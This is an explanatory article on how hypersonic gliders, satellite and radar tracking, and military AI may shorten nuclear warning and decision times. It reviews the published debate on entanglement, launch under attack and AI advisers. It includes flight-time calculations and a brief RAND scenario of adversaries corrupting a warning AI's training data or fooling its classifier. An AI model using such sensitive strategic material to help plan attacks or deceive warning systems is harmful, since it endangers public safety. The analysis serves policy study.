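# AI, hypersonic weapons and compressed decision time in nuclear crises

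## Warning time, decision time and the claim that both are shrinking

When one nuclear-armed state fires missiles at another, the target state will usually learn of it before anything lands. Warning time is the time from the first detection of the attack to the first impact. Decision time is the part of it left to the leader after officers have assessed and reported the missiles and before orders must go out. Many analysts argue that new missiles and military AI are shrinking both, and so making a nuclear war that nobody wanted more likely.

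Warning time and decision time depend partly on the attacker's missiles and partly on the defender's early warning and nuclear command and control. Early warning consists of the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and track the missiles. Nuclear command and control is the wider system of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The American system is the best documented, so most of the times given below are for the United States.

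### From launch to launch order

A missile fired from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach a target in the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its rocket while it is still burning. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a satellite constellation in geosynchronous orbit that detects a launch within minutes. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that wants silo missiles taken off high alert, gives three minutes as the upper limit for detection. That leaves about 27 minutes of warning time.

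After the rocket burns out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track the missile. Under US procedure, a warning counts as a viable threat only if two sources that work on different physical principles, in this case satellites and radar, agree, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). Congress ordered the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. Radar confirmation can come much later than the satellite alert. The radars of the late 1950s gave 15 minutes or more of warning, so up to half of a 30-minute flight could be over before they detected the missile.

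Officers at the warning centres have three or four minutes to judge whether the alert is genuine and pass it up the chain. They weigh the international situation as well as the data. But the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that in two past American false alarms, crews took eight minutes to sort out confusing readings, and their superiors relieved them of duty.

Senior commanders then confer and brief the president for no more than a minute. The US Congressional Research Service describes this stage as an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. An aide carries a satchel that reportedly holds prepared war plans. To order a strike, the president picks a plan and reads out identification codes from a card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, which passes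 it to the crews. Silo missiles can launch within a couple of minutes of the decision, and submarine missiles within 15. Silo missiles also need time to get clear of the silo fields. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put Minuteman missiles, the American silo-based type, at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast allows much less time. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) gives its flight time as 10 to 15 minutes. The table subtracts the longest published allowance for each step from the flight time. For the submarine cases, it uses the allowances for a silo launch.

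| Minutes | Silo missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine missile, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order sent, own missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the decision | 15 | 0 | 5 too few |

Fifteen minutes is too generous even for the silo case, because the sum leaves out the commanders' conference and the time needed to reach the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows the president at most 12 minutes, "and likely much less". The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it under ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it as low as two or three. These estimates vary widely, though people often quote the number as if it were settled. The wait for radar could account for much of the variation. If nobody briefs the president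 until radar has confirmed the attack 15 minutes before impact, the briefing and the launch leave seven minutes to decide, or three if the assessment also has to start at that point.

In the submarine columns, these allowances leave a president no time at all to decide. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, also in the National Security Archive collection, already discussed firing on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. Any new weapon said to shorten warning should therefore be compared with submarine missiles, and not just with the half-hour flight from a Russian silo.

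After 33 interviews with specialists, including former heads of Strategic Command, Chambers and colleagues describe a process that loops between working out what is happening and working out what to do, with no presumption that it ends in a launch. They object to picturing it as a conveyor belt from alert to launch. General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command and the first head of Strategic Command (1992 to 1994), remembered a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch", in remarks quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Butler was describing the early 1990s, and the later study reports that the scripts for the conferences held during this process have since become less interrogative. Still, a president who is legally free to wait can be under heavy pressure not to. A launch order is irreversible, and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019)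 points out, if the president dies before acting, getting a valid decision from a successor will be very hard.

### Who needs to decide in minutes

This haste is needed for only one option, launch under attack, which means retaliating after warning of an attack but before its warheads land. Critics tend to call it launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the official name misleading because nobody can be sure that a nuclear attack is under way until something explodes. The practice entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

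Whether a state needs the option depends on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A counterforce strike, which aims to destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can use them, threatens that capability. If neither side could gain much from such a strike, the result is strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. War is still possible then, but Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it should come only if someone deliberately chooses it.

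A state that is confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack can wait before responding. In the United States, only the silo-based missiles would present the president with a real choice between using them and losing them, because silos cannot move, while bombers can take off and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Chambers and colleagues argue that if an attack threatened a few silos, the president would have little reason to hurry, since hundreds of other land-based missiles and the submarines would remain. They argue that the pressure would be high only in a massive counterforce strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. US policy across several administrations has therefore been to keep the option of launching under attack without relying on it.

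The same study acknowledges that this reassurance is incomplete, because surviving submarines are of no use if orders cannot reach them. A president who thinks communications are about to fail, or who expects to die in the next ten minutes, may feel rushed no matter how many warheads are safe at sea. So decision time depends on the strength of command links as well as the number of surviving weapons.

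Chambers and colleagues say that keeping the option helps deter an attack, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies, in effect, that submarines already deter and that the option mainly adds a risk of launching on a false alarm. They disagree largely over how much extra deterrence the silos provide, which nobody can measure directly.

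As of 2016, the United States and Russia had launch-on-warning options in their war plans, and each kept roughly 900 missile warheads on high alert. Britain and France had missiles at sea at lower readiness. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea stored their warheads apart from their delivery systems.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, describes China's work on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which resembles launch on warning. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Pentagon's assessment that China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, very likely to support this capability. Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to The Washington Times' account of the report (2025). That is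 at least as fast as the American figures above. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* reproduces the report's wording that China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024, and the Pentagon expects that China will likely keep refining it and training for it through the decade. Many of the report's data stop in late 2024 or early 2025, as War on the Rocks noted. The official evidence therefore shows that China is working towards launch under attack, but does not establish that it can already do it. False alarms are also more common early in the life of a new warning system, which makes this period risky.

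### Gliders and cruise missiles

"Hypersonic" means at least Mach 5, five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second. The warheads of ordinary medium- and long-range ballistic missiles also go that fast, but the new weapons differ because they manoeuvre on the way. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) divides them into two types. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket and then glides to its target, turning as it goes through the upper atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile uses an air-breathing engine to power its flight.

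The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that a glider is no faster than a ballistic warhead and that US satellites would probably detect its booster's launch as they would any other. They could not tell where the glider was heading. A defender might therefore know early that an attack had begun but learn its target only late, which is a separate problem from a shorter flight time.

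Russia's glider is Avangard, a nuclear weapon carried by long-range SS-19 missiles. The Russian military announced the first two in December 2019, and some analysts expect the number to stay small. China has deployed the DF-17, a medium-range missile that can carry a glider and reaches perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. It has also reportedly tested a glider on a rocket that first goes into orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding the warning sensors that face north, which would cut warning time more directly than manoeuvring does. The US Army, Navy and Air Force all have glider programmes, none known to be for nuclear warheads. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reported that the country still lagged behind both rivals, although officers had asked to send the Army's delayed Dark Eagle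 missile to the Middle East for possible use against Iran.

The DF-17's range makes it a weapon for a regional war, against bases and ships in Asia, where warning works differently. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 Strategic Command manual that newer rules may have replaced. The manual required warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous, but for forces in a region it put speed first and accepted more false reports. If that is still the practice, the looser standard applies to warning of the attacks with the shortest flight times.

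### A claim in four links

The argument that speed is making nuclear war more likely joins several separate propositions:

1. Faster or less predictable missiles cut the warning that a state gets.
2. AI speeds up conventional war, above all the finding and striking of targets.
3. Leaders who fear being too late adopt riskier nuclear postures or hand more of the work to machines.
4. Errors that people would once have caught therefore lead to escalation.

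Most of the theory dates from 2018 onwards and usually covers one or two of these links at a time. Evidence for one link does little to support the others, because a missile can shorten warning time without changing any state's posture, and states can also change posture for reasons unrelated to missile speed.

The warning time for a missile attack depends on how long the weapon flies and when satellites and radars can track it. Chambers and colleagues expected high-speed manoeuvring vehicles and advanced cruise missiles to make warning harder, and wrote that failure to detect them in time "may compress the time available". Whether it does can be calculated from the weapon's flight time and the point at which sensors can track it.

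There is some evidence from military operations that AI speeds up conventional war. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, and that this significantly reduced the time targeting took. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the case doesn't show how faster targeting would affect a nuclear crisis. A faster conventional war would have nuclear consequences only if it affected an opponent's nuclear forces or the sensors and communication links they depend on. This would usually happen through entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces or command systems, which means that an attack on one can threaten the other.

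China's move towards launch on warning may be a response to shorter warning times, but the motive is disputed. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) finds in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' views of who the main adversary is. If so, fear of the United States may explain the new silos, regardless of hypersonic missiles. The signs on automation are mixed. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data, and in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks. If they work, such tools could give a leader back some minutes. Britain, China, France and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz expects states' choices to depend on their second-strike capability,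 with the least confident states taking the most dangerous risks with AI, but admits that the evidence is still too thin for an empirical assessment.

The last link requires the most things to go wrong at once. A false warning has to get past the checks, reach a leader who has a prompt option, and persuade that leader to use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, would make the first of these more likely. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly distrusted a satellite alarm, and a successor who trusted the software more might accept a similar one. However, Chambers and colleagues note that every past false missile warning was identified before the president had to make a decision. They worry more that a hurried leader in a real war will misread the purpose of a genuine attack.

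## Calculations of flight and tracking times

The first of these links, that new missiles shorten the warning a state gets, is the easiest to test because flight times can be calculated from physics. A glider fired from western Russia at the eastern United States would take about 25 minutes, compared with roughly 30 for a ballistic missile on its usual path. A ballistic missile on a lower path would arrive sooner than either.

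### Flight times

Tracy and Wright (2021) got these results in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* by simulating a glider and a ballistic warhead launched on the same rocket, so that any difference in arrival time came from the path. (Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists at the time.) They simulated the warhead on two trajectories. The minimum-energy trajectory is the high arc that reaches a given distance most efficiently, and it takes the warhead more than 1,000 kilometres up. On the depressed trajectory, the rocket turns sharply towards the horizontal while still burning, so the warhead stays much lower and has less far to travel.

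The simulated glider copies the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that last flew in 2011. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) estimated from the test data that the HTV-2's lift was 2.6 times its drag. The simulated glider begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch point, at an altitude of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres a second.

From then on it only slows down. A glider needs lift to stay up, and lift always comes with drag. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs*, derive a drag force that amounts to this rate of slowing:

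deceleration = g × (1 − V²/Vₑ²) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is gravitational acceleration, V the glider's speed, Vₑ orbital speed (about 8 kilometres a second) and L/D the ratio of lift to drag. At 6 kilometres a second, the glider is close enough to orbital speed to need lift equal to only 44% of its weight, and it slows by about 1.6 metres a second every second. At 3 kilometres a second, it slows twice as fast. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres, while a ballistic warhead coasts through space with almost no drag until it re-enters the atmosphere.

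The table shows the warning and decision times calculated from the flight times, again allowing three minutes for detection and 15 for all the steps together.

| Minutes | Flight time | Warning time | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, usual high arc | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Glider | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Ballistic missile, depressed trajectory | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| Submarine missile fired from close in | 10 to 15 | 7 to 12 | 0 or less |

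The 21-minute figure is for a flight of 8,500 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, half the weight of the glider. Tracy and Wright used equal weights in their main comparison. This favours the glider, because a modern nuclear warhead can weigh 500 kilograms or less.

They call the glider's gain over the usual arc modest. The five minutes it saves are a modest share of flight time, but they are a third of the decision time in the table and exceed the lowest estimates of the time a president would have. Still, a state that fears losing those minutes already had to fear a depressed trajectory, which takes away more time, and submarine missiles, which leave no time to decide.

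In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that", depending on where it is launched. Tracy and Wright object that the 15-minute figure holds only for a weapon launched much closer to the United States, and that a ballistic missile launched from there would also arrive quickly. The halved time therefore comes from the closer launch point rather than the type of weapon.

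Critics questioned how far the results apply. The Defense News commentary *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) pointed out that long-range gliders are only a subset of the Pentagon's hypersonic programmes, and Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2 was a good model for newer designs. In 2023, Wright and Tracy compared gliders with manoeuvrable re-entry ballistic warheads over shorter ranges. Over 1,000 kilometres, a glider that slowed to Mach 5 before its final dive took 20% longer than such a warhead on a depressed trajectory. Over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, it took about 30% longer. For a glider that maintained Mach 9, the gap at 3,000 kilometres shrank to half a minute. Changing the lift-to-drag ratio had little effect on flight time at these ranges.

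Gliders do have an advantage in weight. With vehicles of equal mass, the ballistic missile had to be about 15% heavier than the Mach 5 glider to reach 1,000 kilometres and 50% heavier to reach 3,000. Lower weight matters for a weapon carried under an aircraft, which can bring it closer to the target.

### Satellites and the heat of a glider

Satellites detect a glider's launch as they do any other missile launch, so warning time shrinks only by the difference in flight time. It is less clear whether the defender can track the glider after its rocket burns out.

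Tracy and Wright calculated that air friction heats a glider's surface to well above 1,000 kelvin for most of the glide, while a ballistic warhead in space is usually below 300 kelvin. They then compared the glider's infrared radiation with what two American satellite systems can probably detect. These are the Defense Support Program, which dates from the 1970s, and its more sensitive successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), first launched in 2011. Little public information exists about SBIRS, so they took its detection threshold from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical sensor like it.

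On these figures, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second stays visible to the older satellites for 19 minutes, and to SBIRS until it has slowed to 1.6 kilometres a second. At that speed it could turn at most 200 kilometres to the side or fly 400 kilometres further, which leaves a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania.

Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, redid the heating calculation with a detailed simulation of the airflow and found that the glider would be much dimmer. The figures below are for a glider travelling at 6 kilometres a second, in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power radiated in a given direction. The two satellite systems have separate columns because they detect different bands of infrared.

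| | Defense Support Program | SBIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated detection threshold | 20 | 6 |
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | 370 |
| Candler and Leyva | 2.95 | 22.1 |

Part of the gap comes from the angle at which the glider meets the air. Candler and Leyva calculated that the original heating figures implied an angle of 5.5 degrees, at which lift would be only 0.4 times drag and the vehicle could not hold a level glide. At the correct angle, 14 degrees, the upper surface tilts away from the airflow and stays cooler. They also found that the heating formula, which its inventors had checked against just two Space Shuttle cases, gave temperatures that were too high even at the original angle. Correcting the drag figure made the glider dimmer still, because it would then fly higher, in thinner air.

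In a reply under the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted much of the new data and pointed out that SBIRS would still detect the glider. They also found that an earlier airflow simulation by Niu and colleagues (2019) gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian in roughly the conditions where Candler and Leyva got about 18. The difference in altitude doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

Both sides agree that the newer satellites can detect a fast, long-range glider, but the margin has dropped from about sixty times the detection threshold to less than four, and it shrinks further as the glider slows. Regional gliders, which fly at Mach 5 to 12, are cooler from the start and so harder for SBIRS to detect, and neither side analyzed them in the same detail. The case for satellite tracking is therefore weakest for these regional gliders, which have the shortest flights.

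### What radar loses

Ground radar cannot see through the Earth. An object at height h comes over the horizon at a distance of

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. A glider at 40 kilometres appears about 710 kilometres away. At 5 kilometres a second, that is 2.4 minutes before impact. A ballistic warhead at 1,000 kilometres appears about 3,360 kilometres away, or roughly nine minutes out at 6 kilometres a second. A glider near the end of a long flight would be slower and lower: at 37 kilometres and 3.5 kilometres a second, the same sum gives 3.3 minutes. Real radars may do worse than the geometry allows. Wright and Tracy put their reach against shorter-range gliders at about 400 kilometres or more.

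These calculations assume a radar at the target. The American warning radars in Alaska and Greenland are well forward of most targets, so they can give 15 minutes' warning of a ballistic missile. A glider that passed directly over one of them would be in view for less than five minutes, and an attacker could steer the glider around the radar. But turning adds drag, which reduces the glider's speed and range. At 4 kilometres a second, a turn of just 25 degrees requires a sideways speed of about 1.7 kilometres a second, which is itself hypersonic.

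If radar first detects the glider two or three minutes before impact, the confirmation that US procedure requires comes too late for launch under attack, which takes about seven minutes. The president must then either act on satellite data alone or wait. Losing timely radar confirmation is a bigger change than the five-minute change in flight time.

The glider's target would also remain uncertain for longer. Satellite tracking narrows the set of possible targets during the flight, but the most useful information comes at the end.

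The United States has been developing satellites to close this gap. The Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor satellites sit in low orbits and pass a vehicle's track from one to the next in real time (Law 2023). They would cover far more of the flight than ground radar and give more precise tracks than SBIRS. Wright and Tracy consider the full system, with many hundreds of satellites, difficult and expensive. They also doubt that missile defence needs it, since ground radar can already guide interceptors to this kind of glider. For warning, however, continuous tracking would help a lot, because officers could watch the glider turn and keep revising the list of likely targets. The new satellites would not replace radar as an independent check, because they rely on infrared, as SBIRS does.

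Software could also give leaders longer to think by recognizing a launch faster, as Horowitz suggests. It could save at most about seven minutes, the time that detection and assessment now take, which is more than a glider takes away.

### Hunting mobile launchers

Fast weapons and AI combine most directly in the search for mobile missile launchers. Russia and China rely heavily on these vehicles for their second-strike capability because launchers are hard to destroy if an attacker cannot find them. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a RAND model to estimate how many weapons it would take to be sure of hitting a launcher. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, as well as each weapon's speed and destructive radius.

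Even if the attacker knows exactly where a mobile launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If a submarine-launched missile takes ten minutes to arrive, covering the area a single launcher could reach in that time requires three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76s. One or two nuclear cruise missiles are enough if fired from close by. If the flight takes only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

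Each doubling of the time since a mobile launcher left its last known position quadruples the area in which it could be. Suppose a launcher drives off in an unknown direction at 36 kilometres an hour, or 0.6 kilometres a minute. After t minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(0.6t)², which is 4.5 square kilometres after two minutes, 113 after ten and just over 1,000 after thirty. A higher-yield warhead offsets little of this growth. The W88 has nearly five times the yield of the W76, but using it reduces the number of warheads needed by only two in five.

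The relevant delay is the time since the weapon last received the launcher's position. AI could shorten it by spotting the launcher sooner or by sending corrections in flight, if the weapon can use them. Flying faster or starting closer also shortens it. The US Air Force meant its air-launched ARRW glider to cover about 1,600 kilometres at an average of Mach 6.5 to 8, according to Wright and Tracy. That would take 11 to 14 minutes, which is no shorter than the submarine missile's flight time, and ARRW has no nuclear warhead to make up for the delay. An ordinary cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour arrives in three minutes if released 45 kilometres away, but getting that close to a launcher deep inside Russia or China is very hard. A weapon that averages Mach 8 could arrive in the same three minutes from more than 400 kilometres away, so the main advantage of speed is that the attacker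 can launch from a greater distance.

Geist and Lohn conclude that the attacking forces would have to be based very close to the launchers even with good AI. The attacker would also have only minutes to strike, which would put it under pressure to act and might convince the defender to use its missiles before losing them. They suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers. A limit on distance is easier to check than a limit on software.

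The model rests on unpublished RAND research, so outsiders cannot test its assumptions. Its assessment of AI is also dated. In 2018 Geist and Lohn called the necessary target recognition "forbiddingly difficult", but by 2026 the American military was using AI to identify targets in Iran. Even with better software, the launcher still moves while the weapon is in flight.

Horowitz sets out the case for worrying about AI tracking but doubts much of it. Drones could watch launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine their data with other intelligence almost in real time. But to carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to locate every launcher across a large country at the same moment, pass those positions to its weapons and fire them, all while the defender is trying to hide. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances were independent, it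 would destroy all 50 about one time in 13. Horowitz expects the risk of missing some to make an attacker hesitate.

Submarines are even harder to track. A navy might hope to place a line of sensors across a narrow passage, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out the submarines that cross it. Underwater drones would then have to follow them quietly for a long time on small batteries, and report back through water, which carries signals poorly. Horowitz thinks that even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors to monitor that it won't be feasible without better batteries, smaller electronics and better AI.

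## The theoretical arguments and their critics

Missile flight times are only a small part of the theory of how speed could lead to nuclear war. Analysts often cite four works for the combined claim about missiles and AI, but most of these works make a narrower argument. Acton wrote about conventional attacks on the systems that warn of a nuclear strike, Geist and Lohn about AI's effects on nuclear strategy, and Horowitz about the pace of conventional war. Johnson comes closest to connecting AI, speed and nuclear escalation in a single account.

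### Attacks on warning systems

Many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear missiles and the conventional missiles that regional defences try to shoot down, so an enemy in a conventional war has good reason to destroy the satellites. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that attacks on such dual-use systems could cause inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts escalate a conflict in ways nobody intended or foresaw. He names three mechanisms: crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

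Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. If the United States, at war with Russia, bombed Russian warning radars because they also track American satellites and could help Russia attack those satellites, Moscow might conclude that its nuclear weapons were next. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes two other ways this fear could arise. China or Russia may be unable to tell whether American forces hunting submarines are after attack submarines or those that carry nuclear missiles. American forces could also hit nuclear weapons by mistake, because some Chinese nuclear missiles look much like conventional ones, and the DF-26 can reportedly carry either kind of warhead.

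Misinterpreted warning occurs when a state mistakes a conventional attack on its command or warning systems for preparation for a nuclear strike. It can happen even when the state is sure its own weapons would survive. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of a Russian attack on American warning satellites. Russia would be trying to help its conventional missiles get past the defences in Europe, but to Washington "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

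The damage-limitation window concerns a later stage of the war. American strategy includes plans to destroy some enemy nuclear weapons and shoot down others if a war turns nuclear. Finding mobile missiles takes elaborate sensors and communication links. If China began to destroy those systems in a conventional war, American leaders might fear losing the chance to limit the damage before they needed it, and act early. In a preface added after publication, Acton explains that the argument doesn't depend on the plans working. He thinks they would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that leaders might not understand this or might be reluctant to give up the option.

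Most of the responses that Acton and colleagues expect stop short of nuclear use. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats. If it lost its warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice. The United States might strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory. Each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to use nuclear weapons. They expect Russia to use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, probably in a limited strike meant to frighten the United States into backing down.

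These mechanisms depend more on misreading than on haste, but the loss of satellites would also shorten warning time. If radar were the first to detect a missile from a Russian silo, the United States would lose about 12 minutes of warning, more than twice the loss caused by a glider, and would have no second type of sensor to confirm the attack.

The abstract of Acton's article mentions neither AI nor hypersonic weapons. His paper with Li and Zhao does not mention AI either, and comes nearest to it in a passage on uncrewed submarine hunters. His later essay, *For Better or for Worse* (2019), also leaves out AI but does discuss hypersonic weapons. Long-range gliders could threaten radars, transmitters and satellite ground stations, and hypersonic interceptors could threaten airborne command posts, which are currently the hardest communication links to destroy. Conventional gliders would also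 give an attacker a new reason to destroy warning satellites, because the satellites would probably be the best means of detecting a glider launch. In the essay, Acton focuses on what hypersonic weapons could destroy and does not mention shorter flight times.

### Would a leader really strike first?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory that entanglement could lead to nuclear war. Writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, they argue that the theory rests almost entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a leader who fears losing nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because the leader could also surrender, negotiate, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide mobile missiles. They argue that firing first is worse than almost any of these because it invites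 the attack the leader fears.

Their reasoning amounts to a comparison of expected losses. A leader should strike first only if

p × D > R

where p is the leader's estimate of the chance that a disarming attack is coming, D is the loss from that attack, and R is the expected loss from retaliation after striking first. Kroenig and Massa think that p is usually small. They also think that an opponent with second-strike capability could retaliate at least as destructively as it could attack, so R is no smaller than D. If that is right, striking first makes no sense even when p is 1.

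This is a strong answer to crisis instability that ends in a deliberate first strike. It also answers part of the worry about misinterpreted warning, because a misinterpreted warning raises p but leaves R unchanged. It is weaker against the damage-limitation window, because the leader then believes that striking now will reduce R by destroying missiles the enemy would otherwise fire. Kroenig and Massa concede that a first strike might make sense to a leader who expected it to disarm the opponent completely, but Acton's mechanism requires only that the leader expect it to reduce R.

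Kroenig and Massa's reply also does little to rule out the earlier steps of escalation. They recommend that a frightened leader consider alternatives such as dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert and making veiled nuclear threats. Acton and colleagues list the same actions as ones an opponent could misread. Kroenig and Massa do accept that alerts and advance permission to launch could raise the risk of an accident, a possibility they call plausible and perhaps worth further study.

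The historical evidence has a similar gap, because it covers the use of dual-capable weapons, while Acton's main concern is attacks on command and warning systems. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons. India used nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in 2019. Nobody responded with nuclear weapons, so leaders evidently do not treat every use of nuclear-capable aircraft as the start of a nuclear attack.

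The closest case to that is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system and Saddam Hussein still did not use chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced nuclear-armed opponents who had hinted at nuclear retaliation. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there is no comparable case involving a nuclear-armed state, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other. The record counts against the idea that entanglement leads easily to nuclear use, but it can't show what would happen in the kind of war Acton describes.

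### AI that leaders fear or trust too much

In the comparison above, p and R are a leader's beliefs, and AI could change those beliefs even if it doesn't work well. This was a central theme of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Between 15 and 19 people attended each one, including nuclear specialists and AI researchers. Geist and Lohn based their paper on these workshops.

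Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps. Complacents thought that the most dangerous tasks, such as finding every mobile launcher despite decoys, would remain too hard for AI. Alarmists feared that AI would make existing nuclear forces vulnerable, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Subversionists expected enemies to trick or hack the AI, which could either increase or reduce stability. A state that was sure it could fool the enemy's tracking software could trust its second-strike capability again, while an attacker that believed it could fool the enemy's warning software might be tempted to strike first.

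The RAND model suggests that mobile launchers would stay hard to hit even with good AI, but Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system is destabilising as soon as the other side believes it works. Their example is Russia, which had planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. They think fear of American threats to the mobile missiles changed this plan. Russia reinvested in Sarmat, a heavy missile whose silo alone would be unlikely to protect it from an attack, which pushes Russia towards launch under attack. If they are right about the motive, fear of being tracked contributed to a riskier posture before anyone had shown that the tracking would work.

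Their other main case is an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. It might first beat people at military wargames, after which commanders would rate its advice at least as highly as that of human advisers. But no real training data exist for a nuclear crisis, and leaders used to the AI's success might not notice a mistake.

An enemy could also cause the mistake by hacking the AI, corrupting its training data or acting in ways meant to mislead it. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would classify as safe while the missiles were on their way. The attacker would not need access to the software. Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence such a decision, while others easily could, and the difference seemed to be one of age.

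Geist and Lohn point out that people have no experience of a nuclear exchange either, so they do not assume that a human adviser would be better. They report agreement that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, and that a mature system could eventually make fewer errors than people. Better AI could also make early warning more reliable, letting a state keep the option of launch under attack with less danger of reacting to a false alarm. But a government that believed it could predict escalation might take more risks, and a rival without the same technology would feel more exposed. The argument does not involve hypersonic weapons.

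### Losing at machine speed

Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human direction. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz focused on these weapons' potential to act faster and to reduce human control over choices on the battlefield.

Horowitz sets out the nuclear consequences again in the 2026 article. Armed forces adopt AI partly to act before an opponent has time to respond. The opponent may then fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or are dead before they can make one. To avoid this, it might adopt launch on warning, give commanders advance authority to launch (pre-delegation), or automate part of the process. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick, intuitive judgment.

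The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the best-known precedent. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up communication rockets carrying the order to fire. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union apparently rejected a fully automatic version, nicknamed "Dead Hand", and kept a person in the process. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Russian media say it still exists and uses some kind of AI.

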